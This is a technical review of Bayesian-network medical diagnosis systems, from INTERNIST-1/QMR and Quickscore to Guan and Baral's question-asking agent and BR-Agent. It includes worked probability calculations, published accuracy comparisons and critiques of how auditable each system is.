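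INTERNIST-1 was a diagnostic program for internal medicine, built at the University of Pittsburgh, and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was its successor. A doctor entered a patient's findings, and the program ranked diseases with a scoring scheme only loosely based on probability. The lasting product was the knowledge base, which took about 25 person-years of work, according to *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 2013; first published in 1991). The knowledge base lists the findings associated with each disease and gives each pair a "frequency" from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an "import" from 1 to 5, for how important it is that the doctor explain it.

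Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, turned this material into QMR-DT, a Bayesian network. They used the INTERNIST-1 version, which has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links between them. For the conditional probabilities, they asked one of QMR's main developers what range each frequency stood for and took the midpoints, which were 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. The priors came from the discharge records of about 192,000 hospital patients and ranged from 0.02 for common diseases such as asthma down to 0.00002. For the leaks, one team member judged how likely it was that a significant disease explained each of 44 findings, and the team fitted a line relating these judgments to the imports. A fast heartbeat has a leak of 0.153, because it often occurs without any of the listed diseases.

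An auditor can trace each of these numbers to its source and see how rough it is. For example, all 40,740 links share five values. Middleton, Shwe and colleagues also found an error this way, which they describe in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. The hospital records listed 3,000 discharges for primary aldosteronism, an adrenal disorder, all for women, so the program gave men a prior of zero. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, and the program therefore gave the disease a posterior of zero in a test case where it was the correct diagnosis. The team traced the zero to the records and entered 1,000 discharges for men instead.

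### Exact inference and Quickscore

With 534 diseases, applying Bayes' rule directly means summing over 2⁵³⁴ combinations of diseases. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a computer doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to do this.

Heckerman (2013; first published in 1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, found a much faster exact method, called Quickscore. It relies on the noisy-OR rule, which lets the huge sum for an absent finding collapse into a product with one factor per disease:

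P(finding absent) = (1 − prior₁ × q₁) × (1 − prior₂ × q₂) × …

The q values are those of the noisy-OR rule, and the formula leaves out the leak. Present findings don't collapse in this way, but the program can work out their probability from absences. For two findings, A and B:

P(A and B present) = 1 − P(A absent) − P(B absent) + P(A and B absent)

This example uses cough and lung rales, with the conditional probabilities from the earlier worked example, but now a patient can have an upper respiratory infection, pneumonia, both or neither. The illustrative priors are 0.1 for the upper respiratory infection and 0.02 for pneumonia. The three absence terms are 0.92308, 0.98107 and 0.91980, so the probability that both findings are present is 1 − 0.92308 − 0.98107 + 0.91980 = 0.01565. A similar calculation with pneumonia assumed present leads to its posterior, 0.81. The posterior of the upper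 respiratory infection is 0.28. The two posteriors add up to more than 1 because there is a 9% chance that the patient has both diseases.

Three present findings need eight terms, and each additional present finding doubles that number. Heckerman's program usually took less than a minute for nine present findings on a Macintosh II, a desktop computer of the late 1980s. Henrion reports a time of about ten minutes for 12 findings on a later Macintosh and describes the method as too slow for many more.

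### One disease per patient

Guan and Baral avoid exponential growth in computation through the one-disease assumption described earlier, under which doubling the number of diseases or answers only doubles the work. In the example above, this assumption gives pneumonia a probability of 0.81 and the respiratory infection 0.19. The probability for pneumonia is correct, but the one for the infection is too low because the assumption ignores patients who have both.

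They defend the assumption by arguing that full inference is impractical for many real-time uses and that one disease per case is common in some kinds of practice. The first argument is weaker than it looks. In one of their test sets, a disease has about 11 possible symptoms, and a patient has only some of these. Quickscore needs 1,024 terms for ten present findings, which is trivial for a modern computer. Choosing a question means repeating the calculation for every possible question and answer, but that should still take only seconds.

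Shwe and colleagues rejected the one-disease assumption because patients in internal medicine often have several diseases. They still tested it, along with other simplifications. Middleton and colleagues ran several versions of the network on 23 cases from a medical education series.

| Version | Correct disease ranked first | Correct disease in first five |
|---|---|---|
| QMR's original scoring | 11 | 21 |
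| Full network | 12 | 18 |
| Network limited to one disease | 13 | 20 |
| Full network, equal priors | 10 | 18 |
| Full network, equal leaks | 12 | 14 |

Neither the one-disease assumption nor equal priors made a statistically significant difference. But Guan and Baral had deliberately selected cases with a single disease, so the one-disease assumption could not have hurt the results here. The one-disease version took 3 seconds per case, compared with 94 minutes for the full network, which they had to approximate by random sampling.

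The result for priors also gives only limited support for using equal priors in a symptom-inquiry agent, as Guan and Baral do. The 23 cases had an average of 18 present and 20 absent findings, including laboratory results, and that much evidence can outweigh almost any prior. An agent that asks eight questions has much less evidence. In the earlier worked example, pneumonia had a probability of 0.295 after the cough, well behind the respiratory infection. With equal priors, pneumonia would have a probability of 0.563 and be the leading diagnosis.

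Giving every finding the same tiny leak significantly worsened the rankings, and in one case moved the correct disease, giant cell arteritis, from first place to 352nd. Guan and Baral's formula has no leak, so a disease without a link to a reported symptom gets a probability of zero and stays there, whatever the patient says next.

### Choosing a question and stopping

To choose a question, the program lists every disease that could explain a symptom the patient has reported, then every other symptom those diseases can cause. It asks about whichever of these other symptoms has the highest expected information gain. Guan and Baral measure this gain directly on the disease probabilities, whereas BSODA measures it mainly in its latent space.

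The published formula differs slightly from the standard one. It treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no variable and adds up the changes, so it counts some information more than once. For lung rales in the worked example, this gives 0.66 bits instead of 0.34. The printed expansion of the Kullback–Leibler divergence also has the wrong probability inside one of its logarithms.

The stopping rule also appears to contain a misprint. In the printed pseudocode, the program makes its diagnosis when the best question's score is above a threshold and asks the question when the score is below it. This would end the consultation when a question was most useful. The program was evidently meant to do the reverse and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. The results support this reading. With 200 diseases and a limit of 15 questions, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.10 cut the average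 number of questions from 12.4 to 8.5, whereas under the printed rule a higher threshold would have led to more questions.

Because of these slips, an auditor could not recompute the system's decisions from the paper alone. Guan and Baral have released their code, though, so the auditor can check which formula the system uses.

Every question can score low while the agent is still uncertain, for example when two diseases each have a probability of 0.5 and no question separates them. The program names the most probable disease even then, because it has no rule for abstaining.

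### Searching two questions ahead

One-step search can end a consultation too early because it undervalues questions that are useful only in combination, as Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013; first published in 1991) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. Checking every possible sequence takes too long, so when no single test is worthwhile, their program ranks the tests by individual value, then checks the first two as a group, the first three, and so on. If any group is worth its total cost, the program recommends the first test and starts again after the result.

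Guan and Baral use a more direct search. For each possible first question and each answer to it, their two-step version finds the best second question. It then scores the first question by how much the two answers together are expected to change the disease probabilities. This favors a question whose answer reveals little by itself but shows which question to ask next. Two-step search takes much more computation. With 300 possible questions, it examines about 360,000 outcomes, compared with 600 for one-step search.

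Earlier evidence gave little reason to expect much benefit from looking more than one step ahead. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of congenital heart disease in which one-step search did not significantly reduce accuracy. However, one-step information gain did badly in a 2026 test of ProbMedTOD.

### Tests on simulated patients

Guan and Baral's main tests use two public sources of disease and symptom probabilities. SymCAT, a symptom-checking database, gives abdominal aortic aneurysm, for instance, a 0.53 probability of causing sharp abdominal pain and 0.35 of causing back pain. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) catalogs the signs of hereditary diseases. Neither source includes priors, so Guan and Baral gave every disease the same prior.

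Guan and Baral simulated 10,000 patients for each test. The simulator picks a disease, then includes each of its symptoms at random, using the listed probabilities. The agent starts with one symptom and has to ask about the rest. The table shows how often each system ranked the right disease first, with the average number of questions in brackets. FIT is an earlier version of BSODA. The last column is the accuracy of the same Bayesian network when it is given every symptom.

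| Test | REFUEL | FIT | One-step search | Two-step search | All symptoms known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymCAT, 200 diseases | 53.8% (8.2) | 55.7% (12.0) | 57.9% (8.9) | 71.5% (8.1) | 71.8% |
| SymCAT, 300 diseases | 47.7% (8.4) | 48.2% (13.1) | 50.1% (8.7) | 67.4% (6.9) | 69.3% |
| SymCAT, 400 diseases | 43.0% (8.9) | 44.6% (14.9) | 46.9% (10.3) | 64.8% (7.1) | 66.4% |
| HPO, 500 diseases | 64.3% (8.1) | 76.2% (5.3) | 98.1% (4.9) | 98.7% (2.7) | 98.9% |
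| HPO, 1,000 diseases | 40.1% (14.2) | 68.7% (11.1) | 96.5% (6.7) | 98.3% (3.2) | 99.3% |

The Bayesian network beat both neural systems in every test, by particularly large margins on HPO. However, the simulator generated the patients from the same probabilities that the network uses to diagnose them, so the network's assumptions were exactly true, an advantage no agent has with real patients. The neural systems had to learn those probabilities from examples. For SymCAT, He and colleagues generated a million training patients.

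The comparison still shows how much accuracy a neural network can lose by approximating a calculation that a program could do exactly. On SymCAT, FIT was at most about two percentage points less accurate than one-step search, though it needed more questions. On HPO, it was 22 to 28 points less accurate.

The Bayesian network has an advantage on HPO because the diseases there share few symptoms. In the 500-disease test, the average symptom belongs to 2.5 diseases, compared with 7.0 in the 200-disease SymCAT test. Because the formula has no leak, the opening symptom rules out nearly all the other diseases, and a few questions are enough to choose among those that remain. This would be dangerous with real patients, because a single symptom not listed for the right disease would rule that disease out. He and colleagues warn that synthetic patients often inflate accuracy, because the simulators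 make very simple assumptions about how diseases and symptoms are related.

The results for two-step search are harder to interpret because Guan and Baral do not specify whether the agent asks one question after each search or both questions of the best pair. With a limit of ten steps on the 200-disease SymCAT test, two-step search reached 70.6% in an average of 7.1 steps, against 57.9% in 8.9 for one-step search. If the agent asks both questions and counts them as one step, 7.1 steps would be about 14 questions. One-step search reached 67.6% with 14.8 questions, so the advantage would shrink from 13 points to three. With 400 diseases, it would still be about nine points. Two-step search therefore seems to help, but perhaps by much less than it appears to in the table.

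### Tests on Muzhi and Dxy

The two small datasets of real consultations provide a fairer test, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Guan and Baral estimated the probability of each symptom given a disease by counting how often the symptom was present in that disease's training cases. They report accuracy for these tests, but not the number of questions asked.

| Dataset | REFUEL | GAMP | FIT | Guan and Baral |
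|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzhi | 71.8% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 65.5% |
| Dxy | 75.7% | 76.9% | 81.1% | 80.8% |

On Dxy, their system did about as well as FIT and better than the two reinforcement learning systems. On Muzhi it came last, with about 93 correct diagnoses out of 142, roughly ten fewer than the others. Chance could explain part of this gap, but the system clearly didn't keep the large advantage it had in the simulated tests.

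Guan and Baral attribute the Muzhi result to the dataset's small size and to differences between its training and test cases. They also suggest that GAMP and FIT do well because imitating earlier consultations is enough on these datasets. But the neural systems learned from equally few cases, so the dataset's size alone can't explain the result.

The absence of a leak probably contributes. In each dataset, three pairs of symptom and disease appear only in the test cases, so counting gives them a probability of zero. A patient who has one of these diseases and reports the paired symptom cannot receive the right diagnosis, whereas a neural network would usually only become less confident in it. Adding a small leak, or starting every count slightly above zero, would take almost no effort and keep the disease possible.

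Counting also treats symptoms the doctor never asked about as absent. If the doctors rarely asked about lung rales, few records mention them, and the estimated probability of rales is too low even for pneumonia. Guan and Baral expect their method to perform very well with a large set of real diagnoses. More data would make the estimates steadier, but it wouldn't correct this bias unless the records also showed which symptoms the doctors had asked about.

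### Editing the network, and its limits

Guan and Baral claim three practical advantages. The first is that the system needs no training. If a hospital adds a disease or corrects a probability, the change takes effect at the next consultation, whereas a neural system has to be retrained. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, which can take a lot of work, as it did for the QMR knowledge base. Guan and Baral propose that medical experts set the initial values and that a hospital update them from its own patient records.

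The second advantage is that a doctor has control and can enter or change any finding at any point, replace the suggested question, or end the questioning. The disease probabilities remain valid for whatever answers the program has, because they do not depend on who chose the questions. A deep dialogue policy, by contrast, can behave unpredictably if a doctor leads it into a conversation unlike those in its training.

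The third is that clinicians can inspect the reasons for every decision. This is largely true, because a log of the consultation would be a full audit trail of the kind described earlier. But clinicians could not tell from the log whether an entry in the probability table was correct. The equal priors, for example, are known to be wrong, and every consultation relies on them.

Guan and Baral also assume that patients know whether they have each symptom and always answer correctly. Because the network has no leak, one mistaken "yes" can rule out the right disease for the rest of the consultation. The system also needs answers as coded symptoms. A language model could do the coding without changing how the network calculates disease probabilities.

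The system's remaining weakness is how it chooses questions. Guan and Baral acknowledge that their search aims to change the disease probabilities as much as possible, not to make the final diagnosis correct. A question that moves a disease from 0.60 to 0.95 scores well even if the agent would have named that disease anyway. They suggest that reinforcement learning could train a policy directly for accuracy while the Bayesian network still made the diagnosis, though this would bring back the training that their system avoids.

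## BR-Agent: how the Bayesian network and the neural question chooser work together

BR-Agent, short for Bayesian Reinforced Agent, resembles an improvement Guan and Baral suggested for their own system. A Bayesian network infers the disease, and reinforcement learning trains the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues also let training adjust the probabilities inside the Bayesian network, which makes the agent more flexible but can change what those probabilities mean.

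At each turn, the agent works through four steps:

1. The Bayesian network computes the probability of every disease from the coded answers so far.
2. If the most probable disease passes a threshold, or the agent has reached its turn limit, it names that disease and stops.
3. Otherwise, two matrices score every symptom in light of the disease probabilities, and a small neural network decides how much weight each matrix gets.
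4. The agent asks about the symptom with the best combined score and adds the answer to its record.

BR-Agent computes its question scores from the disease probabilities. Liu and colleagues modeled this order on doctors, who ask about a symptom because they suspect particular diseases. The deep Q-network of 2018 instead scores questions and diagnoses in parallel. At the turn limit, BR-Agent names the most probable disease, even if its probability is low, so it never abstains.

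### Links and starting probabilities

The program draws an arrow from a disease to a symptom if the number of cases in the dataset that record both exceeds a threshold. Because this is a raw count, common diseases get arrows more easily. With a threshold of 5, a symptom found in 2% of 300 bronchitis cases would get an arrow (six cases), but one found in 10% of 50 pneumonia cases would not (five cases). Saley and colleagues consider such counts unreliable evidence of a clinical relation in a small set of records, and take the arrows for ProbMedTOD from medical references instead.

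Each disease's prior starts as its share of the cases in the dataset. For the symptoms, BR-Agent uses full probability tables, with an entry for every combination of linked diseases, instead of the noisy-OR rule. Liu and colleagues set the starting values as follows:

P(symptom | diseases present) = cases with the disease and the symptom ÷ cases with the disease, if exactly one linked disease is present

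P(symptom | diseases present) = 0.5, for every other combination

A symptom with three linked diseases has eight entries. Counting fills three of them, and the other five start at 0.5. With five linked diseases, counting fills 5 of 32 entries, and with twelve it fills 12 of 4,096.

Liu and colleagues describe the 0.5 as a random guess. A guess is hard to avoid for patients with two or more diseases, since the datasets contain none. But 0.5 is also the starting value for patients with none of the linked diseases, and the datasets contain plenty of those, so their value could be estimated by counting. Starting at 0.5 for these patients can make a symptom lower the probability of a disease it should raise. Suppose only hand-foot-and-mouth disease is linked to herpes (here, the blisters typical of that disease), and 40% of its cases mention them. The network then starts with a 0.4 probability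 of herpes in patients who have the disease and 0.5 in patients who don't, so a "yes" to herpes lowers the probability of hand-foot-and-mouth disease, which training has to correct.

### From answers to disease probabilities

BR-Agent computes the disease probabilities by variable elimination, an exact method that removes unobserved variables one at a time by summing over their possible values. A symptom that the agent hasn't asked about drops out immediately, because its probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. The remaining sum is over combinations of diseases. Five diseases have only 32 combinations, but the same sum would be infeasible for the 534 diseases of QMR-DT.

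Here is the calculation for two diseases, with illustrative priors of 0.6 for an upper respiratory infection and 0.4 for pneumonia. The patient has just said yes when asked about lung rales, and the table entries still have their starting values.

| Diseases present | Probability before the answer | Probability of rales | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.50 (guess) | 0.120 |
| Respiratory infection only | 0.36 | 0.05 (count) | 0.018 |
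| Pneumonia only | 0.16 | 0.70 (count) | 0.112 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.50 (guess) | 0.120 |

The products add up to 0.370, of which the two rows with pneumonia contribute 0.232, so the posterior of pneumonia is 0.232 ÷ 0.370 = 0.63. If the network assumed exactly one disease per patient, as Guan and Baral's does, the posterior would be 0.90. The difference comes from the rows for "neither" and "both". Every patient in the datasets has exactly one disease, yet the starting network puts nearly half of the prior probability on those two rows, and the values in them are guesses.

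The calculation uses only multiplication, addition and division, so it is differentiable, which means that a program can work out how much a tiny change in any entry would change the result. Darwiche (2013; first published in 2000), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains why this works for Bayesian networks in general. The probability of the patient's answers is a polynomial in the table entries, and no entry appears with a power above one. In the example, with a, b, c and d for the four entries from top to bottom:

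P(yes to rales) = 0.24a + 0.36b + 0.16c + 0.24d

Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the posterior probability of pneumonia from 0.627 to 0.671. Reinforcement learning requires this kind of information to determine which entries to change and in which direction.

An auditor can also use the same derivatives, because Darwiche shows that they give the change in an entry needed to lower a disease's probability to 0.5. Here, the probability of rales in a respiratory infection would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.31 before the probability of pneumonia fell to 0.5. A doctor who thinks the true figure is 0.10 can therefore see that using it would still leave pneumonia as the most likely disease.

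### Two matrices for choosing a question

Liu and colleagues distinguish between asking about a symptom to confirm a suspected disease and asking to separate that disease from similar ones. Each purpose has its own matrix, with a row for every disease and a column for every symptom.

They call the confirming matrix a conditional probability matrix. Writing n(D, S) for the number of cases with disease D and symptom S, each entry is:

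C(D, S) = n(D, S) ÷ (sum of n(D, S′) over all symptoms S′)

The separating matrix contains the mutual information between each disease and each symptom:

I(D; S) = sum of P(d, s) × log[P(d, s) ÷ (P(d) × P(s))]

The sum covers the four combinations of disease present or absent and symptom present or absent. The program then scales each row so that it adds up to 1. The next table shows both pneumonia rows, calculated from the three-disease table in the earlier worked example.

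| | Cough | Lung rales | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Confirming row | 0.375 | 0.292 | 0.333 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.074 | 0.283 | 0.032 |
| Separating row | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The confirming row favors cough and fever because pneumonia patients have them most often. The separating row strongly favors rales, which are rare in the other two diseases.

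Despite its name, the confirming matrix holds different values from the conditional probabilities in the Bayesian network. The matrix divides a symptom's count by the count of all symptoms recorded for a disease, while the network divides it by the number of patients with that disease. An auditor who read 0.292 as the share of pneumonia patients with rales would be wrong by a factor of more than two.

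Mutual information also ignores whether a symptom makes a disease more or less likely, so a symptom can score highly for a disease because patients with that disease rarely have it. In the same example, lung rales get 0.69 of the separating row for the respiratory infection, although only 5% of patients with the infection have them. A high score can therefore mean that asking about the symptom would help to rule the disease out.

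The two matrices stay the same throughout a consultation, and only the disease probabilities that weight their rows change. Expected information gain, however, has to be recalculated after every answer. BR-Agent's shortcut takes little compute, but it can still raise a symptom's score for separating pneumonia from a disease that earlier answers have already ruled out.

### The weight that the neural network sets

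The neural network's only output is a number between 0 and 1, called μ. Its inputs are the answers so far and the disease probabilities, P(disease). The question scores are then:

score = μ × P(disease) · C + (1 − μ) × P(disease) · I

The dot means the program multiplies each disease's row by that disease's probability and adds up the results. A higher μ gives more weight to confirming and less to separating.

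Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who probably has either hand-foot-and-mouth disease or an upper respiratory infection. Fever is common in both, while herpes is less common but typical of hand-foot-and-mouth disease. The calculation below uses illustrative numbers.

| | Fever | Herpes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming row, hand-foot-and-mouth (probability 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Confirming row, respiratory infection (probability 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
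| Weighted confirming score | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Separating row, hand-foot-and-mouth (probability 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separating row, respiratory infection (probability 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weighted separating score | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| **Combined score at μ = 0.3** | 0.36 | **0.64** |
| **Combined score at μ = 0.7** | **0.60** | 0.40 |

At μ = 0.3, the herpes score is 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.64, and the agent asks about herpes. At μ = 0.7, it asks about fever; the choice switches at μ = 0.53. In Liu and colleagues' own case, μ was 0.3, the agent asked about herpes, and the patient's "yes" raised the probability of hand-foot-and-mouth disease to 0.96. Across their datasets, μ averaged 0.44, which puts slightly more weight on separating the diseases.

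In this example, the neural network can determine the choice by itself. The agent chooses herpes if μ is below one third and fever if μ is above two thirds, whatever the disease probabilities are. Apart from their influence on μ, the disease probabilities affect the choice only when μ is between those values.

The neural network still has far less control over the questions than a deep dialogue policy. It can only shift the balance between two fixed ways of scoring, so it can't make the agent ask about a symptom that both matrices score near zero. An auditor who knows μ can recompute the question exactly. But μ comes from weights with no stated medical meaning, so the auditor can see that the agent gave more weight to separating, but not why.

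### Training by reward

No dataset labels the best question at each turn, so Liu and colleagues train BR-Agent on the outcomes of simulated consultations. The agent receives a reward for a correct diagnosis, a penalty for a wrong one, and a penalty for each question that gets a negative answer. The last penalty discourages questions meant to rule out a disease, even though the separating matrix assigns them value.

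The training method is called advantage actor-critic. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of it to train neural networks to play Atari video games. The "actor" chooses the actions and here consists of the whole of BR-Agent, including the Bayesian network. The "critic" is a separate neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current point onward. After each action, the program compares what happened with the critic's estimate:

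advantage = reward + γ × estimate after the answer − estimate before the question

Suppose the discount γ is 0.9, as in the deep Q-network, and the critic's estimate is 10 before the agent asks about herpes. If the patient says yes and the estimate rises to 16, the advantage is 0.9 × 16 − 10 = 4.4. If the patient says no, the agent pays a penalty of 1, the estimate falls to 8, and the advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −3.8. Training then changes the actor's numbers to make an action with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations, and one with a negative advantage less likely:

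change in the actor's numbers = step size × advantage × gradient of ln(probability of the action)

The gradient measures how each number affects the probability of the action. Another term rewards entropy in the agent's choices, which Mnih and colleagues found keeps the agent from converging too early on a poor policy. The printed formula for BR-Agent adds the entropy itself, presumably by mistake, whereas theirs adds the entropy's gradient.

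Since inference is differentiable, the gradient reaches the Bayesian network's tables. In the herpes example at μ = 0.3, the score for asking about herpes is 0.72 times the probability of hand-foot-and-mouth disease plus 0.52 times that of the respiratory infection. If the question has a positive advantage, training can raise its score by lowering μ or by raising the probability the network assigns to hand-foot-and-mouth disease before the patient answers. If the patient has already reported a fever, training can raise that probability by increasing the network's entry for fever in that disease. The entry then rises because the question about herpes had a positive advantage, not because the records contain more patients with fever.

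A table entry that started as a share of patients can therefore end up as a number that helps the agent earn rewards. It keeps its label, and an auditor can still recompute every posterior from the tables, but comparing the entry with a medical textbook no longer tests quite the same thing. *Differentiable TAN Structure Learning for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Roth and Pernkopf, 2020) describes this problem for Bayesian networks in general. Training a network purely to classify usually improves its accuracy but often discards most of the probabilistic meaning of its tables. The paper combines an objective for classifying correctly with one for matching how often the features occur, and reports that earlier work using this combination kept most of the meaning and sometimes improved accuracy too. Its own tests used images and handwriting, not patient data. BR-Agent's training has no term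 for matching observed frequencies, so the counts influence the tables only as a starting point.

Reward training may also make the agent overconfident. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain set of answers have pneumonia. A calibrated network would give pneumonia a probability of 0.70, but an agent gets the most reward by naming pneumonia every time. If training treats the disease probabilities as the agent's chances of naming each disease, as seems likely, it pushes the probability of pneumonia toward 1. The entropy term counteracts this, but nothing ensures that the two effects balance at 0.70.

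### An earlier hybrid with a network fitted by counting

Liu and colleagues contrast their training with that of a Baidu system that fits its Bayesian and neural parts separately, described in *Towards Interpretable Clinical Diagnosis with Bayesian Network Ensembles Stacked on Entity-Aware CNNs* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2020). The Baidu system diagnoses from a finished hospital record, so it asks no questions. Convolutional neural networks, which detect short patterns of words, process the patient's complaint, history, physical examination and test reports. Another branch takes in the patient's age and sex, along with medical terms that a separate program has found in the text. Together they output a probability for each disease, which the Bayesian network uses as its prior.

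The Bayesian network then applies the noisy-OR rule to the findings in the record. Chen and colleagues drew its links from 275,797 records and from medical textbooks. Ten physicians then removed the invalid links, a check that BR-Agent's links don't get. By default, each link's strength is the average of six statistics, including mutual information and several measures from text search. An auditor can recompute this average from the records, but it isn't the share of patients with the finding.

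This table shows how often each version ranked the right disease first. There were 606 test records for gynecology and 214 for respiratory medicine.

| Version | Gynecology | Respiratory medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network alone | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| Neural network alone | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Both | 73.4% | 64.0% |

Adding the Bayesian network produced about 27 more correct diagnoses in gynecology and about four fewer in respiratory medicine. But in respiratory medicine the right disease was among the top three more often (88.3% with the network, 81.7% without). Most of the accuracy comes from the neural network.

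This is awkward for an auditor because the prior is the part nobody can trace. The neural network has also already used the symptoms to produce it, so it isn't a prior in the usual sense, and the Bayesian network then counts the same symptoms again. In the earlier worked example, cough and lung rales raised the probability of pneumonia to 0.857. Using that figure as the prior and applying the same two answers again would raise it to 0.992.

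To explain a diagnosis, the system lists the findings linked to the disease and how many earlier patients with that disease had each one. Three physicians agreed that these explanations supported the diagnosis in a sample of 100 records, but the sample contained only correct diagnoses. *A Hybrid System Based on Bayesian Networks and Deep Learning* (Pavez and Allende, 2024) later used a similar arrangement for mental health, with a language model supplying the prior.

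BR-Agent avoids the double counting because its prior is a number in the network and each answer enters the calculation once. However, its table entries are harder for an auditor to trace, because they result from thousands of small adjustments for reward, whereas Chen and colleagues' link strengths can be traced to counts in hospital records.

### Auditing the pneumonia case

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the Bayesian network gave pneumonia a probability of 0.49, and the neural network set μ to 0.7. The agent asked about lung rales, and the patient had them. The probability of pneumonia rose to 0.97, and the agent made its diagnosis.

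An auditor can start with the rise in the probability of pneumonia from 0.49 to 0.97 after a "yes" to rales. The odds rose from 0.49 ÷ 0.51 = 0.96 to 0.97 ÷ 0.03 = 32.3. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" must therefore be about 34 times as likely with pneumonia as without it in the network (between 28 and 41 times, allowing for rounding). For that ratio to be right, fewer than 4% of patients with the same earlier answers but no pneumonia can have rales, even if every pneumonia patient has them. A doctor can check this against records. It is more plausible if the alternative is a cold than if it is bronchitis, which can also cause rales.

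In the two-disease example with starting values, a "yes" to rales was only 2.5 times as likely with pneumonia as without it, because of the entries set to 0.5. The ratio could reach 34 only if training had changed such entries a lot or the earlier answers had already nearly ruled out the disease combinations those entries cover. Comparing the tables before and after training would show which.

The auditor can then check how a "no" would have changed the diagnosis. If the network gave rales a probability of 0.7 in patients with pneumonia, the same ratio implies a probability of about 0.02 in patients without it, and a "no" would have lowered the probability of pneumonia from 0.49 to 0.23. The diagnosis depended on this answer, so a doctor should confirm it with a stethoscope.

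The value of μ alone doesn't show why BR-Agent asked a question, because μ gives only the weight of each matrix, and a symptom's score also depends on what the matrices contain. Liu and colleagues take μ = 0.7 to mean that the agent asked about rales to confirm its suspicion of pneumonia. In the illustrative pneumonia rows above, however, rales would get 0.7 × 0.292 = 0.204 from the confirming matrix and 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.218 from the separating one. On the confirming part alone, cough (0.263) and fever (0.233) would both score higher than rales, so the separating part makes the agent choose rales. An audit trail for BR-Agent should therefore record both parts of the score for the leading symptoms, in addition to μ.

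The agent also produces a short diagnosis report, which gives the 97% confidence and lists supporting symptoms. These are all the symptoms that the agent found by asking and that have an arrow from pneumonia. An arrow shows only that the disease and the symptom often occur together in the data, and a linked symptom can still lower the probability of a disease if it is more common in others. In the earlier worked example, 60% of patients with a respiratory infection had a cough, but reporting one lowered the probability of that infection from 0.700 to 0.689. Under this rule, the report could still list the cough as support for a respiratory infection. It would also leave out every "no", although negative answers can change the probabilities just as much.

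## BR-Agent: test results and what its probability tables show

Liu and colleagues tested BR-Agent on simulated patients from Dxy, Muzhi and their own new dataset, GMD-12. It was the most accurate system on all three, but only the gain on GMD-12 was too large to attribute to chance. BR-Agent's probability tables are readable, though many of their numbers are guesses.

### Building GMD-12

GMD-12 has 2,374 cases, more than three times as many as Muzhi, and covers 12 diseases and 118 symptoms. Liu and colleagues started with 17,000 records from several hospitals and kept the 12 most frequent diseases. The patients had agreed in writing to research use. A program extracted the symptoms and diseases from the text, and the team matched each one by hand to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Three experts checked the result.

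The diagnoses in GMD-12 come from hospital doctors instead of an online chat, which is an improvement. But the doctors who judged the symptom lists in Muzhi and Dxy gave a sample of 200 GMD-12 cases an average score of 1.65 out of 2, only slightly higher than Muzhi's 1.60.

GMD-12 is probably easier in one respect, because it covers diseases with little in common, including coronary artery disease, conjunctivitis, thyroiditis and rhinitis. In *DDO*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested a later system on GMD-12 and found that asking questions did not improve accuracy for conjunctivitis and slightly lowered it for thyroiditis. Some of those records open with only one or two vague symptoms.

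### Accuracy and symptom recall

The table gives accuracy, with symptom recall in brackets. A2C-GCN is a neural policy trained by the same method as BR-Agent.

| System | Dxy | Muzhi | GMD-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 73.1% (24.5%) | 65% (4%) | 62% (5%) |
| A2C-GCN | 74.0% (16.9%) | 69% (9%) | 72% (36%) |
| KR-DS | 74.0% (34.2%) | 73% (13%) | 69% (21%) |
| GAMP | 76.9% (17.0%) | 73% | not tested |
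| BR-Agent | 84.6% (48.6%) | 76% (67%) | 82% (50%) |

The gain of 7.7 points on Dxy equals eight patients in the usual test set of 104. On Muzhi, 3 points is about four patients out of 142. Jia and colleagues tested on 239 GMD-12 cases, and in a set of that size 10 points is about 24 patients. A rough margin of error for the difference between two systems is 11 points on Dxy, 10 on Muzhi and 7.5 on GMD-12.

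Reinforcement learning results also vary from run to run, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much theirs varied. Jia and colleagues trained one version of their own system three times and got an average of 85.3% on Dxy. Their main comparison uses the best run, at 87.5%, a difference of about two patients.

BR-Agent's gain on Dxy also depends on which systems it is compared with. Liu and colleagues cite FIT, the earlier version of BSODA, but leave it out of their comparison. Guan and Baral list FIT at 81.1% on Dxy, and their own network reached 80.8%. BR-Agent diagnosed about four more patients correctly than either system. On Muzhi, *NeuralSympCheck* (2022) reports 74.5% for a neural model, which is two fewer correct diagnoses than BR-Agent.

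Later neural systems have scored higher than BR-Agent on GMD-12. Jia and colleagues list accuracies of 85.9% for MTDiag and 90.4% for HAIformer, a transformer system designed to work with doctors. On a test set of 239 cases, MTDiag would make about 9 more correct diagnoses than BR-Agent, and HAIformer about 20 more. The test cases may differ slightly, because Jia and colleagues removed cases with no opening symptoms.

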